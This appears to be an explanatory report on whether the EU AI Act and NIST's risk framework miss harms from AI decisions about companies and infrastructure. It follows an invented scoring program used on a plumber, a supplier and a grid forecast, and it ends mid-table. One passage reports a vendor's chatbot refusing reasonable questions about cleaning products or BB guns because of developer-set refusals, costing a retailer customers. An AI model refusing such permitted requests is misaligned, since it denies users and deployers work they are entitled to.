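# Harms that person-centred AI regulation misses when decisions target organisations or infrastructure

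## How AI rules decide which decisions to examine

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) is the law and official guidance that governs how organisations build, sell and use AI systems. Few of its rules apply to every system. Lawmakers mostly sort systems by risk and impose heavy duties on a smaller group, so which systems face those duties depends on what counts as a risk. In much AI law, that means a risk to the health, safety or rights of individuals. Yet many AI decisions are not about an individual. A bank may use AI to rate a company, a manufacturer to rank its suppliers, and a power network to predict demand. People may still suffer when such a decision goes wrong, but it affects them less directly, and part of the loss falls on organisations.

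The European Union's AI Act is the main example of a law built this way. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps current, presents the Act as a pyramid: a few prohibited practices at the top, then high-risk systems, then systems subject only to transparency duties, and at the base everything the Act leaves unregulated. The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products.

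### The parts of a rule

Such a rule has a trigger, a protected interest and duties. The trigger is the fact that brings a system under the rule. The protected interest is what the rule exists to defend, and it determines whose harm counts. The duties are what somebody must then do. In food hygiene law, for example, selling food to the public is the trigger, the diner's health is the protected interest, and keeping the kitchen clean is the duty. A duty can apply even when the protected interest is not at risk, so the kitchen must be clean even on a day when nobody would have fallen ill. A rule can also leave out real harm to other interests, such as the loss to a wholesaler whom the restaurant never pays.

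The law also divides those who can suffer a loss into natural persons, who are human beings, and legal persons, which are organisations, such as limited companies, that can hold rights and duties in their own name. A sole trader, who runs a business alone without forming a company, remains a natural person even where business debts are concerned. EU law uses the term "undertaking" for anyone who carries on an economic activity, whatever their legal form, so a sole trader is both an undertaking and a natural person. A person-centred rule is one that applies only if an AI system affects, or makes decisions about, individual human beings.

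### One program, three decisions

In an invented example, a software firm sells a program that reads past records and returns a score from 0 to 100. A bank uses it to assess a plumber, a sole trader, who wants a loan for a van, and refuses because the score is low. A car manufacturer uses it to assess its parts suppliers and drops a limited company with 60 employees. A grid operator uses it to assess its forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand, and buys little reserve power because the program rates the forecast as reliable. All three scores are wrong. The plumber would have repaid the loan, the supplier would have delivered, and tomorrow will be much colder than the forecast assumed.

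| Decision | Who loses directly | Who may lose indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| The sole trader's loan | The plumber, as applicant and as owner of the business | The plumber's household, any assistant, customers waiting for repairs |
| The supplier's contract | The company, which loses revenue | Its owners, its 60 employees, its lenders and own suppliers, other manufacturers that need its parts |
| The demand forecast | The grid operator, which must buy emergency power at a high price | Households, hospitals and firms if supply fails, and the public that depends on them |

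The supplier's case is difficult for a person-centred rule because sixty people may lose their jobs over a score that contains no information about any of them. In the grid case, far more people are at risk, and none of them is the subject of the decision either.

A purchasing manager with a spreadsheet could have dropped the same supplier for the same bad reason, so evidence that the harm is real does not show that AI made it worse. Whether any law examines the decision is separate from both questions.

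### The two routes to high-risk status

The AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. According to *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, these duties include risk management throughout the system's life, quality criteria for training data, and technical documentation drawn up before sale. Most of the duties fall on the provider, who develops the system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. Some fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

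The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that classifying a system requires knowing its intended purpose. This is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Classification therefore depends on the declared use and hardly at all on the code, so the same software can be high-risk when a bank uses it but fall outside the high-risk rules when a manufacturer does.

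The Future of Life Institute's *Article 6*, an online copy that includes the 2026 amendments, sets out two routes to high-risk status. Under Article 6(1), the product route, a system must meet two conditions. First, it must be a safety component of a product, or itself a product, covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I. Second, that product must need a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an outside body before the product goes on sale. Typical products are lifts, toys and medical devices. A paragraph added in 2026 ties this route more closely to people's health and safety, because a product that needs the outside check solely for other risks, such as radio interference that endangers nobody, does not meet the second condition. The scoring program is not part of any such product, so it does not qualify as high-risk by this route for any of its three users.

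The other route, Article 6(2), classifies the uses listed in Annex III as high-risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* reproduces the list, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A use that is not on the list is not high-risk under this route, however much damage it does, until the Commission adds it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

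The drafters gave their reasons in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 6 Classification Rules for High-Risk AI Systems* prints the relevant recitals beside the article. Under Recital 52, stand-alone systems belong on the list of high-risk systems if their intended purpose poses a high risk to "the health and safety or the fundamental rights of persons", taking into account how severe and how likely the harm would be.

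The entries do not all work in the same way, and the three decisions fare differently under them:

- **The plumber.** Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. A sole trader is a natural person, so on a plain reading the bank's use is high-risk. (The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) contain a separate section on entries with this limit.)
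- **The supplier.** No entry covers rating a company or choosing between suppliers. The employment entry covers hiring, promotion, dismissal, the allocation of tasks and the monitoring of workers. A score for the employer is none of these, even when it ends 60 jobs.
- **The grid operator.** Electricity supply does appear, under critical infrastructure, and that entry has no requirement that the system decide about a human being. It covers only safety components, however, and whether software that rates a forecast is one is open to argument.

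The Act is more person-centred in some entries than in others. Recital 55 justifies the infrastructure entry partly by the danger to life and health on a large scale, and partly by "appreciable disruptions in the ordinary conduct of social and economic activities". For the credit entry, the reasons in recital 58 are a person's access to money, housing, electricity and telecommunications, and the risk of discrimination. A company refused credit may well go out of business, but that harm is not among these reasons.

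### The exemption, and whose harm it weighs

Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk to the "health, safety or fundamental rights of natural persons", for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system must meet one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents; it improves work that a human has already finished; it detects departures from earlier patterns of decision without replacing the human assessment; or it only prepares material for a later assessment. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. The exemption is never available to a system that profiles natural persons, which means evaluating personal aspects such as economic situation or reliability by automated means, as the bank's program does with the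 plumber.

The exemption in Article 6(3) applies only to systems that Annex III covers. Annex III never covered the system at issue, so the exemption does not explain the supplier's position. It can affect a covered system, such as one that falls within the infrastructure entry but only prepares data for an engineer's assessment. In judging whether that system's risk is significant, the provider must weigh the danger to people but can leave out the losses of every factory on the network.

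The words "of natural persons" also limit which fundamental rights count. Recital 48 lists the rights that matter for classification, including intellectual property and the right to an effective remedy, both of which companies can hold. For the exemption, however, only the rights of a company's owners and staff count, not the company's own. The EU legislature amended Article 6 in 2026 to add three paragraphs about products and safety components, but left this wording unchanged.

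Recital 2 is considerably broader. Under it, the Act should be applied in a way that helps protect "natural persons, undertakings, democracy, the rule of law" and the environment. On that wording, the Act is meant to protect the dropped supplier. Recital 46 is narrower. Under it, high-risk status should be limited to systems that significantly harm the health, safety and fundamental rights of people in the EU, a limit justified as a way to minimise restrictions on international trade. Recital 58 mentions a high risk to "legal and natural persons", but only in passing, in a sentence about leaving room for innovation in public administration.

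A lawyer for the supplier could argue from these passages, but probably without much success. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles of an EU law, but a recital cannot create a duty that the articles lack, and no reading of "undertakings" will add supplier scoring to a closed list. Recital 2 does show that the drafters had businesses in mind when they described the Act's purpose, even though the trigger they chose mostly leaves out decisions about businesses.

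### When the EU duties begin

None of the high-risk duties applies yet, even to the bank. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the full text of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It set two new starting dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I

An independent guide to the amendments, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, puts the delay at 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for products. The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. According to the European Parliament timeline, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

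A high-risk system put on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the duties unless its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A scoring program that a bank bought in November 2027 and never significantly changed could therefore stay exempt permanently, even though it scores people. The same regulation moved machinery to a part of Annex I where only a few of the Act's articles apply and the duties have to come from sector law.

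### A wider list of harms with no duties attached

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, took a much wider view of who and what AI can harm. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which guides organisations that design, deploy or use AI, defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. Those who can suffer the consequences include "individuals, groups, communities, organizations, society, the environment, and the planet".

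A chart in the framework lists examples of harm to people, organisations and ecosystems. The organisational examples are damage to business operations or reputation, losses from security breaches, and loss of money. The ecosystem examples include harm to interconnected and interdependent elements and resources. They also include, as Vice's *AI Could Harm the Global Financial System, Supply Chain* reported, "harm to the global financial system, supply chain, or interrelated systems". Both the dropped supplier and the manufacturers that depend on its parts fit this scheme. The organisational examples read most naturally as losses to the organisation that runs the AI, though the wording does not limit them to it.

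The framework has no legal trigger, because it is voluntary and meant for any sector and any use. Each organisation decides how much risk to accept. The car manufacturer could follow the framework fully, record the danger to its supplier, and decide that the danger is tolerable.

Even NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the web version of the chapter on risk, suggests giving higher initial priority to systems that use personal data or whose outputs affect humans directly or indirectly. Systems that interact only with other computers and learn from non-sensitive data, such as measurements of the physical environment, may start with lower priority. At first, the grid operator's program seems to belong to this second group. But NIST warns that systems which never face a human "can have downstream safety or social implications". A power failure affects people indirectly, so a careful operator would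 give the program higher priority.

NIST is now revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). Those deletions would not affect the passages on organisations or supply chains. NIST also plans a version of the framework for operators of critical infrastructure, outlined in *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), that covers the industrial control systems used to run physical equipment.

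## Three views on whether there is a gap

Lawyers, officials and industry groups disagree about whether it is a problem that the AI Act covers the plumber's score but not the supplier's. Critics say person-centred rules miss real harm. Defenders think the narrow scope is right, because a company's loss differs in kind from a person's and companies have other ways to protect themselves. A third group, mostly in finance, thinks the Act doesn't need to cover decisions about companies because other law already does.

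Defenders of the narrow scope and people who rely on other law often both advise leaving Annex III unchanged, and some organisations make both arguments in one document. But if other law turned out not to protect the supplier, people who had relied on it would have to concede a gap, while defenders of the narrow scope could answer that the supplier never needed protection.

### Harm to society as a whole

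Much of the case for a gap relies on the distinction between individual, collective and societal harm that the legal scholar Smuha (2021) drew in *Beyond the individual*, while the AI Act was still a proposal. Smuha treats harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and distinguishes the three by whose interest is set back. If a biased facial recognition system leads the police to stop a man because of his skin colour, he suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across the group the system disadvantages. Societal harm is damage to an interest shared by society as a whole, and it is more than the sum of harms to individuals. Even people the system never scans have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

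Smuha gives two more examples. A campaign that uses personal profiles to manipulate voters harms the democratic process, and so affects people it never targeted. When officials rely on a system whose output they cannot assess, they become less accountable for the legality of their decisions. This weakens the rule of law for everyone, including people who never go to court.

EU law leaves most legal challenges to the individuals directly affected, and Smuha identifies three obstacles they face. The first is the knowledge gap problem, where people often do not know that a system has harmed them or cannot prove it. The second is the threshold problem, where they know about the harm but their loss is too small to justify the cost of a claim. The third is the egocentrism problem, where they have agreed to the practice in return for some personal benefit, giving up a protection that also mattered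 to others.

Better access to the courts would not fully solve this, because societal harm often appears late and usually comes from many uses of a system. Responsibility is also hard to assign, since several firms may have built the components, several employees may have shaped the decision, and a network of organisations may use the same application. Smuha compares this to pollution, where a single discharge may do little and nobody may be able to prove a personal injury. Environmental law therefore lets members of the public challenge certain unlawful decisions without showing a loss of their own, and Smuha's proposals for AI follow that model.

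Individual rights can sometimes achieve a great deal for society. Smuha cites the Urgenda case of 2019, in which the Dutch courts relied on human rights to make the state cut greenhouse gas emissions faster. But such cases typically require proof that individuals were harmed.

None of these examples has a company as its victim, and the dropped supplier fits the scheme badly. It is not an individual in the ordinary sense, and one firm's lost revenue is not damage to society as a whole. The grid operator's forecast fits better, because everyone shares an interest in a reliable electricity supply. The obstacles to a lawsuit also apply to companies, although Smuha does not make that argument. The supplier may never learn that it was dropped because of a score, a claim may cost more than the contract was worth, and its managers may have accepted the manufacturer's purchasing terms to win the business.

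### Lawful systems whose effects add up

*Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by the trade policy adviser Heidi Lund for Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, builds on Smuha's work and applies it more directly to business. Lund is concerned with systems that comply with every rule. A single recommendation of one product above another on a shopping site harms nobody, but if the site does this for millions of users over several years, it can change what people buy and which sellers they see.

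Lund sorts these effects into informational risks (what information circulates), cognitive risks (how people interpret it) and behavioural risks (what they then choose). Existing law addresses all of them poorly. Product safety law focuses on defects or concrete injuries. The AI Act prohibits some forms of manipulation and regulates listed uses. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess systemic risks, but Lund considers that duty too vague to enforce where the content is lawful. Market surveillance authorities handle products and platform regulators handle services, while societal risks "have no single regulatory owner".

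Businesses appear in this analysis mainly as competitors. A marketplace whose rankings favour a few dominant suppliers can shut out the rest as effectively as a trade barrier, and smaller firms may lack the data to respond. In an interview about Kommerskollegium's *Collective Societal Risks*, Lund adds that access to markets increasingly depends on exposure through algorithms. This example is close to the case of the dropped supplier, because a ranking is a decision about a seller.

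Lund disputes the objection that regulation would stifle innovation, arguing that risk assessment before sale has steered innovation in medicines, food additives and financial products without preventing it. The comparison has some force, but medicine regulators can rely on trials with measurable outcomes, whereas Lund concedes that behavioural and cognitive harm is difficult to define, prove and attribute.

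The evidence is also uneven. Lund cites large field experiments showing that what a platform displays can change what its users do offline, including a 2012 study of political mobilisation that involved 61 million people. For effects on trade, Kommerskollegium acknowledges that empirical evidence "is still limited" and that researchers dispute how much filter bubbles matter. Lund therefore describes a plausible way for lawful ranking to exclude firms, but does not measure how many firms lose business or how much they lose. The analysis recommends firmer use of existing law rather than new legislation.

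### Organisations that depend on other firms' AI

Organisations figure as victims in their own right in work by Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*. Their subject is the AI supply chain, the network of firms that provide computing power, data, models and tools to whoever sells the finished product. They list nine mechanisms of harm and separate the consequences of each for individuals, organisations and whole systems. Three of the mechanisms are, in their view, new to AI and result from these supply chains:

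| Mechanism in Hopkins and colleagues | Individuals and groups | Organisations | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffused responsibility: no single firm answers for the outcome | Few ways to hold anyone liable | Few ways to hold anyone liable | Less trust, lack of standards |
| Reduced optionality: few providers, and high costs of leaving one | Economic harm, loss of choice | Economic harm, loss of autonomy | Less innovation |
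| Homogenisation: many products share the same models or data | Loss of choice | Security vulnerabilities | Less resilience |

In one of their examples, a retailer hires a vendor to supply a customer service chatbot. The developer of the underlying model has trained it to refuse certain topics, so the chatbot will not answer reasonable questions about cleaning products or BB guns, and the retailer loses customers. In another, a provider updates its model and introduces an error into another firm's product that is built on it. That firm may not know about the change and may be unable to reverse it.

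The organisations in these examples are AI customers. The dropped supplier is worse off in one respect, because it bought nothing from the software firm and so has no contract to rely on. It may not know that the firm exists. Hopkins and colleagues show that AI can harm a company even when no individual is the target, but they classify harms and do not measure how often each kind occurs.

They present it partly as a correction to official lists of AI risks, which they say "do not account for the risks faced by organizations". They give NIST's risk management framework as an example, but the claim is wrong about the 2023 framework, whose chart of harms has a category for organisations. The risks they mention, which range from weapons to data privacy and environmental impacts, suggest they may have meant NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI.

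A weaker version of the claim holds, because the chart includes little about businesses affected by someone else's AI. A paper from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarised, likewise describes the framework as a set of principles and procedures for "AI enterprise risk management".

The Canadian paper criticises regulation that starts from harms on different grounds, arguing that this focus hides how AI changes whom regulators need to supervise and which of their tools still work. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that fixed risk classes push harm towards whatever they leave unregulated. If so, a vendor might market a scoring program for use on companies to avoid the duties that come with scoring people. But Paz argues mainly from complex systems theory and does not document a case of this.

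Most of these critics worry about society's elections, equality, markets and institutions. Few ask what a company should be able to do when an AI system assesses it wrongly. Someone could accept all of Smuha's arguments and still think the supplier deserves no help.

### The case for a narrow scope

Defenders of the narrow scope distinguish AI systems that can affect fundamental rights from those that affect only economic interests. Gabriele Mazzini, who worked on the AI Act at the European Commission, and the researcher Filippo Bagni apply this reasoning to banks in *Considerations on the regulation of AI systems in the financial sector* (2023), which discusses the Act as originally proposed. They divide financial AI into three groups. The first controls access to services such as credit or health insurance, and can affect a person's right to housing or health. The second personalises services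 such as investment advice. The third concerns "purely economic interests" and, they argue, in principle does not affect anyone's fundamental rights, even indirectly. Their examples of this third group are high-frequency trading, stress tests, the management of capital requirements and pricing strategy.

A rating of a company seems to belong with these economic uses. Fundamental rights exist largely to protect human dignity, which a company does not have. It cannot become homeless or be humiliated because of its skin colour, and it exists to take commercial risks its owners have chosen. Competition also requires some firms to lose customers. A law that treated every lost contract as a potential violation would protect weak suppliers and disadvantage better ones.

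The reasoning is strong for an ordinary lost contract, but weaker for some of Mazzini and Bagni's own examples. A stress test estimates whether a bank would survive a crisis. If the AI behind it is wrong and the bank fails, depositors, borrowers and perhaps taxpayers bear some of the loss. An interest that is purely economic for the bank can therefore matter a great deal to people who have never dealt with it. There is also little difference between a person and a company among the smallest businesses, because the plumber could do the same work through a limited company.

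Restraint also follows from a principle the European Commission adopted at the start. As Mazzini and Bagni describe it, the law should regulate AI "only where strictly necessary to address the risks", with the least possible burden on operators. Industry groups pressed that principle in two consultations on how to apply the high-risk rules, in 2025 and 2026. The second was on the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026).

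The clearest statement about companies is in *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) by the Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents firms that sell software to other businesses. BSA welcomes paragraph 74 of the draft, which it reads as confirming that evaluations of legal entities by other businesses are not high-risk, because companies are distinct from natural persons. It wants the Commission to apply that distinction throughout the guidelines, so that nobody later reclassifies tools for assessing businesses as high-risk. It also values the closed list in Annex III, which it says gives companies "a predictable baseline".

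In *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) calls legal uncertainty one of the most significant barriers to AI adoption. In its 2026 survey, 41 per cent of companies that already use AI expect it to have a strong positive effect on their productivity. When the consultation closed, *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reported that business groups feared the guidelines would cover too many systems. The need for certainty doesn't quite support a narrow scope, though, because a rule that clearly covered every AI rating of a supplier would be as predictable as one that clearly covered none.

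BSA warns that if standard cybersecurity tools counted as high-risk, companies would face an "immense burden" and have less reason to adopt good security. A wider rule could then make infrastructure less safe. BSA does not quantify the burden, but the effect is plausible because a firm can decline to buy a tool that comes with heavy paperwork.

In *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines for high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Association for Competitive Technology (ACT) asks the Commission, on behalf of small developers, to confirm that monitoring, analytics and optimisation tools for infrastructure operators stay outside the high-risk rules unless they are safety components. It also wants lighter documentation for small firms. The grid operator's program, which rates a forecast, is close to the kind of tool ACT has in mind.

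The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents large banks, considers it premature to add uses to Annex III while companies are still adapting to the existing ones. In its response to the Commission, *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025), AFME asks for new entries only when there is clear evidence of risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that have begun to materialise.

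Evidence of harm to companies alone could never meet that test, and much the same is true of the Act itself. The Commission's questionnaire, to which AFME was responding, sets out the conditions in Article 7. The Commission can add a use to the list only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of systems already listed. Proof that faulty scores had ruined a thousand suppliers would not be enough without a link to health, safety or fundamental rights.

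In *Proposal for a regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, its response to the original proposal, AFME also argues that law should be neutral between technologies because using AI does not automatically increase risk. If a manager with a spreadsheet can drop the supplier for the same bad reason, a duty that applies only to AI looks arbitrary. This objection is a good one unless its critics can show that AI makes such mistakes more frequent, harder to detect or more likely to occur in many places at once.

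AFME's *Stakeholder Consultation on the Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-risk AI* (2026) applies the point to simple statistical models. It cites a European Central Bank opinion that highly explainable models should not be classified as high-risk solely because of their use. With such a model, a bank can see exactly which factors lowered an applicant's score. But the model can still be wrong, and the explanation helps the applicant only if the bank passes it on.

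### Whether companies can protect themselves

Another argument for restraint is that companies can protect themselves. A company can negotiate terms, insure against losses, sue for breach of contract and take its business elsewhere, while someone who needs a loan or a job usually has to accept what is on offer. BSA and AFME argue mainly from rights, cost and certainty, and AFME's evidence partly undercuts the claim that companies can protect themselves.

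In its 2025 response, AFME reports that vendors can resist giving their customers information about AI systems, "citing commercial reasons". It wants vendors to provide information including documentation of training data, an analysis of bias, and the known limits of a model. A year later, AFME described "a structural information asymmetry" in which firms that use bought-in AI typically cannot see the training data, the design choices or the results of tests for robustness and fairness. AFME's members include the leading banks in Europe. If they cannot obtain this information by bargaining, a car parts manufacturer is unlikely to obtain it either.

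Hopkins and colleagues point out that changing AI providers may require a firm to retrain models, rebuild its engineering processes and train its staff again. Some providers offer non-negotiable terms that disclaim responsibility for failures, and they have little reason to offer better ones because they have so few competitors.

All this concerns companies that buy AI. For a company that somebody else's AI has judged, the remedies work differently:

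- **Bargaining.** The supplier could ask the manufacturer for a contractual right to see and correct its score. A firm with 60 employees has little leverage over a car manufacturer, unless it makes a part that nobody else can produce.
- **Insurance.** Policies pay out on defined events such as a fire. A customer's decision to buy elsewhere is unlikely to be one of them.
- **Suing.** The supplier would need a legal ground. A wrong score is not usually a breach of contract if the manufacturer was free to end the relationship.
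- **Switching.** The supplier can look for another customer. This is its best option, provided that other manufacturers do not use the same program and receive the same low score.

A company's ability to protect itself therefore depends on its size, its knowledge and its alternatives. The Act already uses similar factors for people. When the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, it must take into account whether those who might be harmed can avoid the system, how easily the outcome can be corrected, and whether there is an imbalance of power. A small supplier could be vulnerable on all three counts. This weakens the case for treating all companies alike, but it does not show that small suppliers need the protection of the full set of high-risk duties.

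Defenders of the narrow scope have a stronger reply to critics concerned with society. The high-risk duties apply to each system separately, and a provider cannot easily test for an effect that appears only when millions of people use many different systems. Kommerskollegium itself accepts that any new measure would need an impact assessment to show that authorities can measure and verify the effects.

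### The case that other law already applies

Some people argue that companies can look for protection in laws other than the AI Act. They can hold this view and still accept that companies suffer harm and that it matters. Their best example is banking. According to AFME, supervisors already validate and monitor credit scoring models under prudential rules, which exist to keep banks solvent, and banks subject those models to their own governance and audits. AFME fears that a second layer of supervision would duplicate requirements, and that authorities in different countries would interpret them differently.

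The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees the sector's main difficulty as applying the AI Act on top of a framework that "already places stringent rules on the use of such models". Its examples include the internal ratings-based approach, under which a bank uses its own models to estimate credit losses and calculate how much capital it must hold. Banks use this approach for loans to companies as well as to people, so unlike the credit entry in Annex III, it does not exclude limited companies.

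However, prudential rules protect a different interest. A supervisor wants to know whether the bank has underestimated its losses. If a model wrongly rejects sound companies, the bank forgoes some profit but does not become insolvent, so this mistake, which hurts the applicant, concerns the supervisor least. Prudential rules do help companies indirectly, because a model that the bank must validate is probably more accurate, but they do not entitle a rejected company to anything.

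Mazzini and Bagni make the argument more broadly, noting that EU law on fundamental rights, data protection, product safety, services and liability already applied to AI before the Act, and that the Commission drafted its proposal to fit around those laws. Under the proposal, a bank that complied with certain banking rules would automatically satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. It could fulfil other duties, such as risk management and record-keeping, as part of its existing procedures. These arrangements show that the drafters accepted sector law as a substitute for some duties. But they concern systems the Act already classifies as high-risk, so they do not show that sector law protects anyone the Act leaves out.

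Under Article 7 of the Act, the Commission must also consider how far existing EU law already prevents the risk or offers effective redress when it decides what to add to the list, but it must disregard claims for damages. This exclusion matters for companies because their usual remedy is a claim for money, and the possibility of such a claim does not count as a reason to keep a use off the list.

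Outside banking, the argument holds only partly. Competition law gives it some support. Kommerskollegium, though a critic, observes that EU competition authorities can act against minor practices whose combined effect distorts a market. Platform law similarly imposes extra duties on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. But a manufacturer that dominates no market probably doesn't break competition law by dropping one supplier because of a bad score.

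Contract law looks less promising, given the terms that Hopkins and colleagues describe. The AI Act strengthens some contracts by requiring firms that supply components for a high-risk system to give its provider the information needed to comply. The Act gives no such right to information to a firm that builds a system that is not high-risk, such as the program that rates suppliers.

Resilience law, which requires operators of essential services to prepare for disruption, fits the grid operator better. It can apply whether the cause of a power failure is a storm, a cyberattack or a bad forecast. The car manufacturer's supplier is very unlikely to be an operator of essential services.

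Critics reply that a patchwork of laws can leave everyone assuming that someone else is responsible. A banking supervisor looks at the bank, a competition authority at the market and a platform regulator at the platform, but none of them is responsible for checking whether an AI system has misjudged a company. People who would rely on these other laws can answer that regulation normally works this way, and that an authority with expertise in electricity or banking will understand a failure there better than a general AI regulator. Both points are reasonable, and the only way to test them is to look at what each law gives the affected company.

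### The facts in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about values. No evidence can settle how much a company's loss should count when no human being suffers from it. The rest turns on questions of fact:

1. **What do AI and data protection law give a company that is the subject of a decision?** If they offer it information or a way to object, the gap is smaller than critics suppose.
2. **Do credit, platform and administrative law fill the space?** Those who rely on other law need to find rights that a company can use, such as a right to reasons or an appeal. Duties owed only to a supervisor are weaker support.
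3. **How much of the AI in power, water and digital networks counts as high-risk?** Critics have a stronger case if the term "safety component" leaves out forecasting and planning tools whose errors can cause a failure.
4. **How far does one firm's failure spread?** If the damage usually stops with the firm and its owners, the narrow scope loses little. If it regularly reaches other firms, workers and the public, a company's loss is no longer a private matter.
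5. **Do shared AI systems make many organisations fail together?** This is the main test of whether AI adds to the harm, and of AFME's argument for neutrality between technologies. It also affects whether a rejected supplier can simply find another customer.
6. **Do the provisions on systemic risk reach these harms?** They might already cover the large-scale effects that concern Smuha and Lund, or they might apply only to a few very capable models or very large platforms.
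7. **Would any proposed change help the affected companies at a reasonable cost?** A gap can be real and still not be worth closing with the AI Act, if the new duties would mostly burden harmless systems or discourage useful ones.

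## AI and data protection law when the subject is a company

The two EU laws most directly concerned with automated decisions are the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data. Neither gives the dropped supplier an explanation of its score or a way to contest it. But the term "natural persons" does not separate people from companies as clearly as it suggests. The Commission reads the AI Act as leaving out some people who own businesses, while a few entries in Annex III can benefit companies.

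That reading comes from draft guidelines published on 19 May 2026, according to the Commission's publication page. The consultation was due to end on 23 July, with formal adoption to follow, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a summary page on its AI Act help desk. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so the passages on companies could still change. Even the final text will not be binding, and paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union. National authorities will probably follow the guidelines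 anyway, and a business that disagrees may have to go to court.

### Systems meant only for companies

Several entries in Annex III apply only to systems that evaluate natural persons. Under paragraph 72 of the draft guidelines, the provider must ask whether evaluating people is one of the system's intended uses, though it need not be the only one. Under paragraph 74, a system intended to evaluate people therefore stays within the entry even if it also scores companies, but a system intended solely for companies falls outside it. The Commission's example of a system outside the entry is one that assesses a company's creditworthiness from its data, balance sheets and financial statements.

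The bank that scores both plumbers and limited companies with one program is therefore using a high-risk system, which the provider has to test. In paragraph 297 of the draft, however, the Commission wants the compliance check to cover only the high-risk purpose where a credit score serves several. Companies may still benefit from better training data and documentation if one model produces all the scores, but a provider that uses a separate model for companies can probably leave that model untested.

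A provider could also sell the two models as separate products. The Commission tries to prevent evasion by treating linked components as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. That would stop a provider from splitting the plumber's assessment into several harmless-looking modules, but not from selling a company-only version, because that version plays no part in such a decision.

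### Sole traders and owners who back a loan

In paragraph 73, the Commission counts sole traders, independent professionals and other self-employed people, such as consultants, designers and journalists, as natural persons in their commercial activity. The example directly below that rule seems to contradict it. It describes a system that sets the credit score of the owner of a small business or company that is not a legal entity. The Commission says such a system does not evaluate a natural person "when it uses only business or company data".

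This is hard to reconcile with the legal status of a sole trader. The plumber's business has no legal existence apart from the plumber, and if the van loan goes unpaid, the bank can pursue the plumber's savings. A score based on unpaid invoices is therefore a judgement about whether a person will repay. The AI Act also takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, under which a sole trader's turnover and payment record are normally personal data. The Court of Justice held in *Manni* (2017), a case about a director's entry in the Italian companies register, that information can be personal data even if it comes from professional activity.

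Two narrower readings would make the example easier to defend, but neither fits its wording well, because it expressly concerns an owner's credit score. One would confine it to partnerships without legal personality, since the accounts of a firm with ten partners reveal little about any one of them. The other would distinguish by purpose, since estimating whether a shop will make a profit differs from estimating whether the shopkeeper pays debts. If the example remains in the final text, a bank could take the plumber's loan out of the high-risk rules by deleting age, address and household income from the inputs and keeping the invoices, even though the score might be just as wrong. Point 5(b) refers to the creditworthiness of natural persons and does not mention the type of data, so the plumber arguably has the better case.

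Paragraph 74 leaves out another group of people. Banks often ask the owner of a small company to guarantee its loan, so that the owner must pay if the company cannot. The Commission accepts that the owner acts as a natural person here, but puts the assessment outside point 5(b), reasoning that the company is the primary beneficiary of the credit. Point 5(b) contains no test based on who benefits. The same example excludes company scoring only if the system does not evaluate anyone's personal finances, but a bank normally does evaluate them when it checks a guarantor.

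The exclusion has a practical basis, because guarantees are so common in small business lending that many loans to companies would otherwise trigger the high-risk duties. Oddly, though, if the plumber forms a limited company and guarantees its loan, the bank can run the same credit check on the same person for the same van, and on the Commission's reading none of those duties would apply.

### Credit, supply, tenders and tax audits

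Profiling a person rules out the Article 6(3) exemption, but it does not put a system on the Annex III list. A company-scoring program that also profiles a human being is therefore caught only if some entry covers what it does to that human being. On the draft guidelines, four common business decisions divide as follows:

| Decision | Outside Annex III | Within Annex III |
|---|---|---|
| Company credit | Scoring a limited company on its accounts, or its owner as guarantor | The program is also intended to score individual borrowers |
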